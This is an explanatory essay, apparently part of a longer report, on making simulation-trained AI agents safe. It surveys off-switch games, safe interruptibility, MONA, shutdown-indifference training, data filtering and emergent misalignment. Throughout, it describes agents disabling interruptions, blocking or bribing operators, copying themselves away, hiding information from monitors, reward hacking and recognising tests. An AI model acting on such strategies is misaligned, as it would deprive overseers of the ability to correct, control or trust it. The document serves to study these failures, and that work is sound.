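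An agent usually has to cause some accidents before it learns to avoid them. In one of the 2017 grid worlds, a robot breaks if it enters the water around an island. Both standard agents learned to reach their goal, but only after stepping into the water more than 100 times. They could see how far away the water was, but their algorithms had no way to treat that distance as a safety limit. A simulation-trained agent could have most of its accidents in the simulator, where they do no harm. However, Ray and colleagues expected developers to move more training into the real world, because simulators are poor at reproducing things like human behavior.

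A cost function, like a reward function, counts only the harms it can detect. The limit on those harms also applies to their average, so if each accident counts as 1, a robot with a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down the house on each job meets a limit of one accident per thousand jobs.

### Penalties for side effects

Since designers can't list every possible harm, some methods penalize change in general. The agent might lose points for making the world different from how it would have been had the agent done nothing. Leike and colleagues point out that this goes wrong when doing nothing leads to a bad result. Suppose a robot delivers medicine to a patient who would otherwise die. The patient's survival counts as a large side effect, so the robot could reduce its penalty by undoing the cure after earning its reward for the delivery.

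Attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed with Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, instead measures how an action changes what the agent could achieve. The agent learns value functions Q₁, Q₂ and so on for some auxiliary goals, and its reward becomes

R(s,a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

If one auxiliary goal is to put a vase on a table, a robot standing next to the vase might expect 8 points for it. Breaking the vase lowers this to 0, so with λ = 0.5 the robot loses 4 points. The penalty also applies to increases in expected points, so a robot that took control of a building's power supply would lose points because it could achieve many goals more easily.

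This method suits a simulation-trained agent because the auxiliary goals can be random and don't require human concepts. It passed several small tests of side effects. In 2020, Turner, Tadepalli and Neale Ratzlaff also tried it in SafeLife, a much richer world based on the Game of Life. With a single randomly generated auxiliary goal, the agents did their tasks with fewer side effects.

But a general agent is supposed to make large changes. Building a factory affects what the agent could achieve in thousands of ways. A penalty strong enough to stop it from seizing the power supply might also stop it from building the factory, and a weaker penalty might permit both. The penalty also measures the agent's own options rather than people's welfare, so the agent could frighten a child without being penalized.

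### Learning to ignore interruptions

An operator sometimes has to stop a robot or take over its controls. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call an agent safely interruptible if such interruptions during training don't change the policy it eventually learns. They prove that some common algorithms already have this property.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a corridor and earn 10 points, or take a detour and earn 8. Half the time, the operator makes it turn around in the corridor, and it earns nothing. The Sarsa algorithm estimates the value of a situation from the action the robot actually takes next, so it values the corridor at 5 and learns to take the detour. Q-learning uses the best available next action instead. It values the corridor at 10, so the robot keeps using it, however often the operator interferes.

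Leike and colleagues tested whether agents would avoid being interrupted. Their test world had a corridor where the agent had a 50% chance of being stopped, and a button that disabled the interruptions. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its actual behavior, pressed the button. Rainbow, which is based on Q-learning, ignored it, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicts.

The same property made Rainbow fail in another world, where a flask of whisky was worth 5 points but drinking it made the agent act at random 90% of the time, so it took much longer to reach its goal. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values each action as if the agent will act perfectly afterward. A version of Rainbow that used Sarsa learned to leave the flask alone. An algorithm that ignores interruptions may therefore also fail to account for the agent's own impairments.

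Safe interruptibility prevents the agent from learning to avoid interruption, but this is only one part of accepting correction, as Yudkowsky (2017) notes in *Interruptibility*. A planner doesn't need experience of being interrupted to avoid interruption. If its world model predicts that a person walking toward the switch will stop its work, it may block the person's way the first time this happens.

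### The off-switch game

An agent might want to keep its off switch if it thought the person holding the switch knew better. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied this with a simple model in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose its action and wait for a person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. The robot wants whatever is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

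Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the true value and decides correctly, deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person allows the good action and prevents the bad one. The robot therefore gains 6 by deferring. In general, its gain is

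Δ = E[π(U) · U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action and π(U) is the probability that the person allows it.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e. This is 4.6 when the person errs 10% of the time and 1.8 when they err 30%. If they err more than about 43% of the time, the robot does better to switch itself off. The table shows what happens as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good.

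| Robot's confidence | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Human error rate that removes the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is 99% confident would bypass a person who is wrong more than 2% of the time. If it is certain, it gains nothing by deferring, even to a perfect judge, and any chance of human error makes deferring worse than acting.

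For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

The first term multiplies the robot's uncertainty by how strongly the person's decision responds to the true value. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the results to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

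Some loss of deference is desirable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But designers can't keep a robot deferential just by making it very unsure what a person wants, because that makes it less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. The person's decision also has to be the robot's only source of information about what they want. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, find out more, and then decide for itself.

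People may also know less than the robot about the situation, a case that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) examines. Even a perfectly rational person can choose wrongly without an important fact, and a superhuman agent would know many facts that its overseers don't.

The most serious problem with applying the off-switch game to a simulation-trained agent is that the game assumes the robot already has the goal of doing what is best for the person. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent is trained on a reward function and may treat the person as another part of its environment. If the robot treats the person's decision as unrelated to the value of the action, deferring to the person is never better than its best alternative.

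Inverse reward design could give an agent some of the uncertainty it needs. As *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains, the agent treats the reward function its designers wrote as imperfect evidence of the one they wanted. If they wrote it for homes without pets, for example, the agent wouldn't infer from the lack of a penalty for stepping on a cat that doing so is acceptable, so it would be cautious around cats. Leike and colleagues considered the early results promising, but those results came from toy problems.

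### Training agents not to care when they stop

Another approach is to train an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. Elliott Thornley and colleagues tried this in the 2024 paper "Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice." Their agents collected coins in small grid worlds and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent played many rounds in a row. Its reward for a round was based on the value of the coins it collected, as a share of the most it could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so longer runs weren't worth more in themselves. The reward also shrank each time the agent chose the same length again.

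Suppose the reward falls by 10% each time the agent repeats a run length, and the agent always collects every coin it can. Over ten runs, delaying shutdown every time earns a total of about 6.5, while five short runs and five long ones earn about 8.2, leaving out a scaling factor. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it does best by choosing a length at random. The agents in the experiment learned to choose close to randomly and still collected coins effectively.

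The hope is that an agent with no preference between long and short runs wouldn't give up anything to avoid shutdown. This assumes that an agent that chooses randomly in training really has no preference, and that it would still have none when it could avoid shutdown in ways it has never tried. A general agent could bribe an operator or copy itself to another computer, and an experiment with one button and some coins can't show whether it would.

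### Short-horizon approval

The methods so far mostly change what the agent is rewarded for, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead the reward makes it plan. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent maximizes only

r_now + r_approval

where r_approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still carry out long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer.

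One test of MONA uses a grid world where the agent should push a single box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees the box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole and score twice. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the second score reinforces blocking the camera. With MONA, later rewards have no effect on that step, and the overseer sees no reason to approve it, even without recognizing it as cheating.

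*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the original data, ordinary training produced cheating in 91.5% of cases and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA and accurate approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested language models. One model had to write tests for a program and then write the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it got less reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't seen. Another model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decide on the applications using only its summaries. With ordinary training, it learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of the summary, which MONA prevented.

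But MONA's overseer has to judge actions without seeing what they lead to. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a frozen copy of the model made from the summaries, the model again learned to hide nationality in the summaries. Having to judge actions without seeing their results is a serious limitation for an agent trained in simulation, because the simulator is meant to let it learn from results. Farquhar and colleagues say that basing approval on simulated results would give up most of MONA's benefits.

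MONA also sacrifices some ability. It would probably never have taught AlphaGo to play Move 37, because people didn't see the point of that move in advance. In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the approval is ideal, and makes the agent at least as good as an expert if the approval is based on that expert's value function. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because it is probably unnecessary while developers can still detect most cheating. MONA can't prevent cheating that takes only one step, so each step has to be small enough for people to evaluate.

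An agent that starts from random behavior would need approval for millions of steps, so a learned model would have to provide most of it. Heath tried this in the camera world. The best run produced no cheating, but only 11.9% of the intended behavior. The test used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The agents had hardly learned to do anything, so the lack of cheating is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

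### Train, observe, patch and retrain

Developers mostly deal with bad behavior by noticing it and changing the training. Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, calls this "the usual agent debugging loop." If a boat goes around in circles to collect points from targets, its designers can add rewards for passing waypoints, or remove the targets, and train it again. This loop is why reinforcement learning has produced many useful systems even though rewards can go wrong in many ways.

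Farquhar and colleagues say that patching works only if people can tell that the behavior is bad, find a change that fixes it without ruining the agent, and replace the old agent with the new one, all before the behavior causes serious damage.

The first two are harder than they sound, even with today's agents. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* applied eight simple checks to self-driving reward functions from leading journals and conferences and found flaws in nearly all of them. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* says that reward functions are usually written by ad hoc trial and error, and warns that this can lead to overfitting. For instance, a reward function that works well with one learning algorithm may work badly with another.

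Byrnes expects the loop of spotting bad behavior and retraining the agent to keep working for a while and then fail suddenly. A capable agent with the wrong goal will plan around the risk of being retrained, as it would around any other obstacle. It might behave well while its developers are watching and copy itself somewhere they can't reach. The developers would see better and better results until the agent was strong enough to stop cooperating.

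One reply is that weaker agents would reveal the problem first. Agents would learn to deceive gradually, so there should be a period when they try to avoid correction and do it badly. Developers could study these attempts and change their methods before a stronger agent succeeded. Recent language models give this reply some support, because developers have discovered and investigated cases in which models cheated on tests or broke into outside systems.

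Byrnes argues that even if developers see the problem in time, they may not know how to solve it. For decades, they have watched reinforcement learning agents exploit their reward functions, and they have fixed individual cases without finding a general solution. Patches can also make the remaining problems harder to see, as the penalty for detected tampering did in REALab. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

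The disagreement therefore depends partly on how long clumsy deception lasts and what developers do during that time. If they treat each failed deception as a bug and train until it disappears, they may mainly select for agents that hide their attempts better. The warning is much more useful if they stop and look for the cause. They could also keep some tests out of training, since an agent that had only learned to satisfy the training checks would be more likely to fail those tests.

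### Methods that need language

Several newer methods for overseeing AI could not be used on an agent without language. In AI safety via debate, two copies of a system argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Byrnes points out that the reward is easy to calculate even when nobody knows the right answer, because the winner gets a point. He doubts that debate would be safe, since the two copies could cooperate to manipulate the judge. Debate also requires a judge who can understand the arguments. Agents in a simulator could show the judge recordings instead. For example, one could demonstrate a plan for storing chemicals, and the other could show a fire that the plan would cause. This would work only for disagreements that the simulator can settle.

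Developers also train language models with written principles. According to a comment on *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, a second language model interprets these principles and turns them into a reward. The same approach could work for a simulation-trained agent if the second model could observe the agent's behavior and judge it against the principles. The agent wouldn't need to read anything. But a strong search during training might find behavior that the learned judge mistakenly approves of. The agent also couldn't use the principles to work out what to do in a situation that training never covered.

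Model-written critiques help people notice mistakes they would otherwise miss. A language model can point out a bug in a program and explain why it matters. If the AI had no language, designers could train a second agent to search for situations in which the first one's plan fails, and show those situations to people. The second agent might be good at finding collisions and broken machines, but much worse at showing that a plan is unfair or dishonest.

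### Designing better reward functions

Byrnes thinks researchers should work directly on the reward function. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning typically has a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, and the rest is about how to maximize it. Yet a tiny change in the reward can completely change the agent. If AlphaZero received a point for losing instead of winning, the same algorithm would make it extremely good at losing.

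Byrnes's companion post, *Reward Function Design*, argues that nearly all existing reward functions depend only on what the agent does and what happens in the world, so they can't penalize a lie that nobody detects. Byrnes proposes rewards that also depend on what the agent is thinking. Designers would need some way to read the agent's network, such as a probe for plans to deceive someone. However, training against the probe could teach the agent to plan in a form that the probe can't detect.

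He uses human social drives as a partial model. People can feel proud or ashamed just by imagining what a friend would think, even if the friend will never find out. He attributes this to the brain's reward system, which responds to thoughts as well as events and can apply an old reaction to a new situation. For example, someone who dislikes seeing a large spider still feels uneasy after closing their eyes, because the thought of the spider triggers the reaction.

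Another proposal is to stop updating some of an agent's desires before they fit the reward function too closely. An agent that values helping people might then keep that value instead of learning that it could get more reward by manipulating them. But if the updates stop too early, the agent may keep crude or mistaken desires, and it may not know how to apply them to new situations. Byrnes thinks that stopping all such updates after a fixed time would be too crude.

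He also suggests that an agent could score plans by more than their final results. For example, a paperclip-making agent could judge each plan both by how many paperclips it would produce and by whether people would stay in control throughout. A plan to take over the world and hand it back later would score badly on the second measure. But the agent would need a reliable concept of people being in control, which a simulation-trained agent might not have.

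None of this is yet a reward function that a developer could use. Byrnes has a hypothesis about how the brain produces compassion, but says it needs much more experimental evidence, including detailed maps of the brain's wiring. He doesn't yet know how to combine his ideas into a single design.

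## Ways such an agent could be safer than a language model

A simulation-trained agent starts without some of the knowledge that makes language models dangerous. It has never read how to culture a pathogen, win a stranger's trust or break into a server, and it doesn't know that anyone is training it. However, it also starts without human concepts, human habits or a language that people can read, and each of these gaps would make it harder to oversee.

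### Ignorance of people and computers

An agent can't talk its overseers into releasing it unless it knows that they exist and what might persuade them, and it can't escape over a network unless it knows something about computers. A language model learns all this from text before its developers give it any tasks. An agent trained only in XLand knows none of it and has no way to learn it there.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes STEM AI, a system based on this idea. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its network to check that it never reasons about anything else. Such a model would be much worse at tricking people than one that understood human behavior in detail. Hubinger also suggests that leaving people out of the training data could make the model less likely to act like an agent,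 because learning to predict agents may make a model more like one.

He thinks even the best possible problem-solver of this kind would probably have goals that conflict with people's, so safety would depend on keeping its attention inside the sandbox. That might still fail, because a model that thinks only about science could build another model that thinks about other things.

Keeping the model in the sandbox also limits what it can do. It might solve problems in protein folding or nanotechnology, but it couldn't run a company or care for a patient. It also couldn't help with alignment research, which requires thinking about people. Hubinger points out that it could therefore give the world much more powerful technology without any better understanding of how to control AI.

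A general agent would have to leave the sandbox, and it would then start to lose its ignorance. A warehouse robot has to predict when people will step in front of it, and an agent that runs a business has to learn what customers believe and want. A capable agent would probably learn these things quickly. It might not even need to understand computers to exploit them, since the agent that found the bug in Q\*bert did so without knowing what a program was.

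### Dangerous knowledge

Experiments on language models give some idea of how long ignorance can last. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological weapons from the training data. A simple program flagged any document containing at least two terms from a list that included "pathogen." The stricter filter dropped every flagged document, about 8% of the main training set. A milder version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last stage of training.

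The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on questions about dangerous biology when they had to judge each possible answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of related scientific text, but the models mostly did not learn it. Earlier safeguards, meant to suppress knowledge a model already has, usually failed within a few hundred steps.

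A simulation-trained agent would be an extreme case of a filtered model, since its developers would have left out every document. But the filtered models could still answer the dangerous questions when given a passage containing the answer. Similarly, the agent's ignorance would protect people only until it could look things up. An agent that practiced in an accurate simulation of chemistry might also discover a new poison without reading about one, much as AlphaZero developed a concept of king safety without seeing a human game.

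Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which removing toxic text from the training data sometimes made models easier to trick into harmful behavior. One explanation is that a model has to understand bad behavior to resist it. An agent that had never met a con artist might likewise be easy to deceive. It could also still learn to deceive others, because competitive games reward feints and concealment.

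### Stories about rebellious AI

Human writing includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers, and a language model might learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training four models that differed only in their training text about AI. They trained one on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most discussion of AI, about 9% of the main training set. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

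The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. In one, the model had to design its successor and could make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the model's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in only some of the scenarios.

| What the model read about AI | Misaligned choices in covered scenarios | Misaligned choices in other scenarios |
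|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so a rate of 45% isn't evidence of a strong tendency toward misalignment. Still, removing text about AI from the training data helped, and a simulation-trained agent would get that benefit automatically. It would miss the larger benefit, which came from training on documents about AI systems that behaved well. Many of those documents describe an AI that considers a harmful action and decides against it.

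The benefit of good examples lasted after all four models went through the same further training. With a prompt that asked for good behavior, the ordinary model then made the misaligned choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI now did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that examples of bad behavior may make it easier to train that behavior away later, which is another reason to doubt that ignorance of it is always safer. These results come from small models answering multiple-choice questions, so they are only a rough guide to what a capable agent would do.

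### Misbehavior that spreads

Teaching a language model to misbehave at one task can make it misbehave at many others, an effect called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes and it began to say that AI should enslave humans. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), insecure code didn't have this effect when the training examples presented it as educational.

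Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause in GPT-4o by comparing its activations before and after training on bad advice. They found several patterns associated with misaligned characters. Amplifying one, a "toxic persona," made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect. When Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini for insecure code or wrong advice on subjects like car repair, it often became misaligned more broadly, and some versions mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their reasoning. The researchers think the training may have drawn on something already in the model, because rewards carry so little information. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this explanation by identifying the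 relevant part of the model's activations before any harmful training.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looked for the source of these characters in human writing. In one model, Gemma 3 27B, harmful training produced misaligned answers at most 35% of the time, while amplifying a single feature in a well-behaved version produced them 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated such features, and kept finding stories about villains and domination. Training on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Human text therefore seems to supply the characters, although training on stories about villains isn't enough to make a model act like one.

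An agent trained in simulation has no fictional or real villains to imitate, so learning to exploit one flawed reward wouldn't lead it to act like an evil machine in other situations. But it also has no earlier good character that further training could restore. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and completely suppressed the misalignment by training it on 200 harmless examples. It is hard to see how so little training could repair an agent that had never learned to be helpful.

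An agent that learns one kind of misbehavior might also take up others, even without a character from fiction to imitate. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that learned reward hacking also began to misbehave in other ways. Wang and colleagues found a narrower effect in models that learned to cheat on real coding tasks. These models did more to deceive people and sabotage oversight, but they did not become broadly malicious. Personas may explain part of this, but the models may also have learned a general lesson that breaking rules and hiding the evidence earns reward. An agent could learn that lesson from reward alone if enough of its simulated tasks had flaws.

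### Watching agents in a sealed world

David Silver told WIRED in April 2026 that simulations will let researchers observe how agents treat others, including less intelligent ones. For example, researchers could put an agent in charge of food that weaker agents need, replay the same moment a thousand times with small changes, and record everything it does. No person would be hurt if it behaved badly. Language models can make such tests unreliable by recognizing them, as o3 increasingly did during its training. An agent with no concept of a test or a simulation couldn't recognize that it was being tested.

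Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, proposes a research program of this kind. He would raise agents in "simboxes," simulated worlds where magic replaces most technology, so that agents could show how inventive they are without learning about computers. People would score how the agents treat one another but never give them the scores, so the agents couldn't learn to please the judges.

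In the largest tests, one agent would gain power over its whole world. It could then either sacrifice its life to bring the other agents back from the dead and give them power, or rule forever at their expense. Researchers could also copy the losing agents out of several worlds and ask which winner's world they would rather live in.

Cannell thinks such agents pose almost no risk of escape. He compares them to a modern genius raised in a village in 400 BCE, who might at best have become a Plato. He worries more about religion, because agents that expect a judgment after death have a selfish reason to be kind, and the judges couldn't distinguish them from altruists. He wants to design worlds whose religions don't promise rewards for altruism.

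The same problem arises whenever an agent benefits from being kind, for instance because a weak agent it mistreats might later become strong and take revenge. Suppose developers try 1,000 agent designs, of which ten produce agents that care about others and 990 produce agents that are kind only when it benefits them. If each test has a 20% chance of exposing a selfish design, about 106 selfish designs remain after ten tests and about one after thirty. But if 50 of the selfish designs produce agents that misbehave only in a situation no simulator includes, such as having access to the real internet, those 50 pass every test and outnumber the good designs five to one.

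An agent could fail in this way without deceiving anyone. It might be kind to every creature in its simulated world but not see people as similar to those creatures.

A commenter in the forum discussion *closing the feedback loop on ai safety research* raises a different objection, that an AI could infer that it is in a simulation and behave differently there. Cannell would prevent this by keeping the agents ignorant of the real world, but people need an agent that knows about it. He proposes using tests in the simulation to choose a design, then training a new agent of that design outside it. The tests would predict how the new agent behaves only if its design mattered much more than what it learned. But he also argues that a mind depends mostly on the environment it learns in, and that a design could be safe in a simulation and completely unsafe if trained on the internet.

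His agents would also have languages, cultures and inner monologues that the judges could read. An agent with no language would be harder to judge.

### A reward function that people can read

The designers of a simulation-trained agent can read its reward function line by line, look for loopholes before training starts, and ask outsiders to do the same. They can also trace what the reward depends on, as researchers do with causal diagrams to find incentives for tampering. Nobody writes down a language model's character in full, because it comes from an enormous amount of text. Tice and colleagues changed their model's choices a great deal by adding about 1% more.

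Knowing the reward helps designers narrow down what goal the agent has learned, because a goal that controls the agent's behavior must usually have led to high reward in training. It doesn't tell them exactly which goal that is, as the CoinRun agents showed by ignoring the coin. But designers can list the things that always accompanied the coin, such as the right-hand wall, and build levels that separate them from it. Such a list would be much harder to make for a language model, which has learned from millions of writers with different aims.

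This advantage shrinks as tasks get broader. XLand's formula fits on one line, but the adaptable reward function that Silver and Sutton propose could be a neural network, which designers can test but can't easily read. Developers also train language models partly with reward code that people can read, such as programs that check answers to math problems.

### Responding to distress

Silver and Sutton point out that an agent that keeps learning could notice when its behavior causes concern or distress and change it. Such an agent could also adapt to a pandemic or a new technology, while an AI system that had stopped learning might keep acting in ways that no longer suited the world.

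Noticing distress is useful only if the agent has a reason to relieve it. A care robot that loses reward for each complaint could treat a patient's pain, but it could also move the patient out of range of the microphone.

Silver and Sutton also expect adaptive agents to learn to work around broken hardware. This would be useful in a power failure, but a robot may be unable to tell a broken motor from one that an operator has switched off, so it could also learn to work around the operator's intervention.

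Continued learning also makes earlier tests less reliable. An agent that treated weaker agents well in 10,000 simulated worlds might behave differently after a year in a business that rewards it for driving competitors out of the market.

### The pace of improvement

Silver and Sutton suggest that the need for physical experience could slow AI self-improvement. An AI might design a drug in an afternoon, but the trials would take much longer. A slower pace would give overseers more time to notice problems.

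This slows progress more when more of the work has to be physical. Suppose each version of a machine takes 10 days to design and 90 days to test. An AI that designs 100 times faster cuts the total from 100 days to about 90. If a fast, accurate simulator then replaces nine tenths of the physical testing, the total falls to about 9 days.

An agent trained in simulation gets most of its experience without waiting for the physical world, as OpenAI's robot hand did, so the pace of physical events limits it less than it limits almost any other kind of learner. Much of the work of improving AI is writing and testing software, which can also go as fast as available computers allow.

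Hardware could also limit how fast such an agent runs. Cannell estimates that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, received the equivalent of 5,000 years of human experience in a few months of training. But in 2022 he doubted that existing chips could run a single agent the size of a human brain much faster than real time. He expected 1,000 chips to run 100 to 1,000 such agents in parallel, as long as the agents shared most of what they had learned. At normal speed, a thousand agents could gain a thousand years of experience in a year, but they would still need ten years to finish ten years of work if each step depended on the one before.

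Errors in the simulator would also slow progress, because developers would have to go back to physical tests. If Sutton is right about how much simulators leave out, the need for physical experience would remain a serious limit on progress.

### What would last after deployment

Some of these advantages come from training without human text, some from containment (the agent can't affect or learn about anything outside the simulator), and several from other sources.

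| Advantage | Source | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing of people or computers | No text, containment | Fades as the agent works with them |
| Has read nothing about weapons | No text | Lasts until the agent can look things up or make its own discoveries |
| Has no fictional villains or rebellious AI to imitate | No text | Lasts unless the agent learns from human writing |
| Can't recognize a test | No text, containment | Fades as the agent learns how people train and test AI |
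| Can't hurt people when it fails a test | Containment | Ends immediately |
| Has a reward function that people can read | Hand-written reward code | Lasts unless a learned reward function replaces it |
| Can respond to people's distress | Continued learning | Becomes useful only once the agent works with people |
| Improves slowly | Physical experience | Applies only to what the agent can't learn in simulation |

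Developers could keep more of these advantages by leaving the agent permanently in the sandbox and taking out only results that people or programs can check, such as mathematical proofs. A language model could work under the same restrictions, but it would already know a great deal about the people checking its work.
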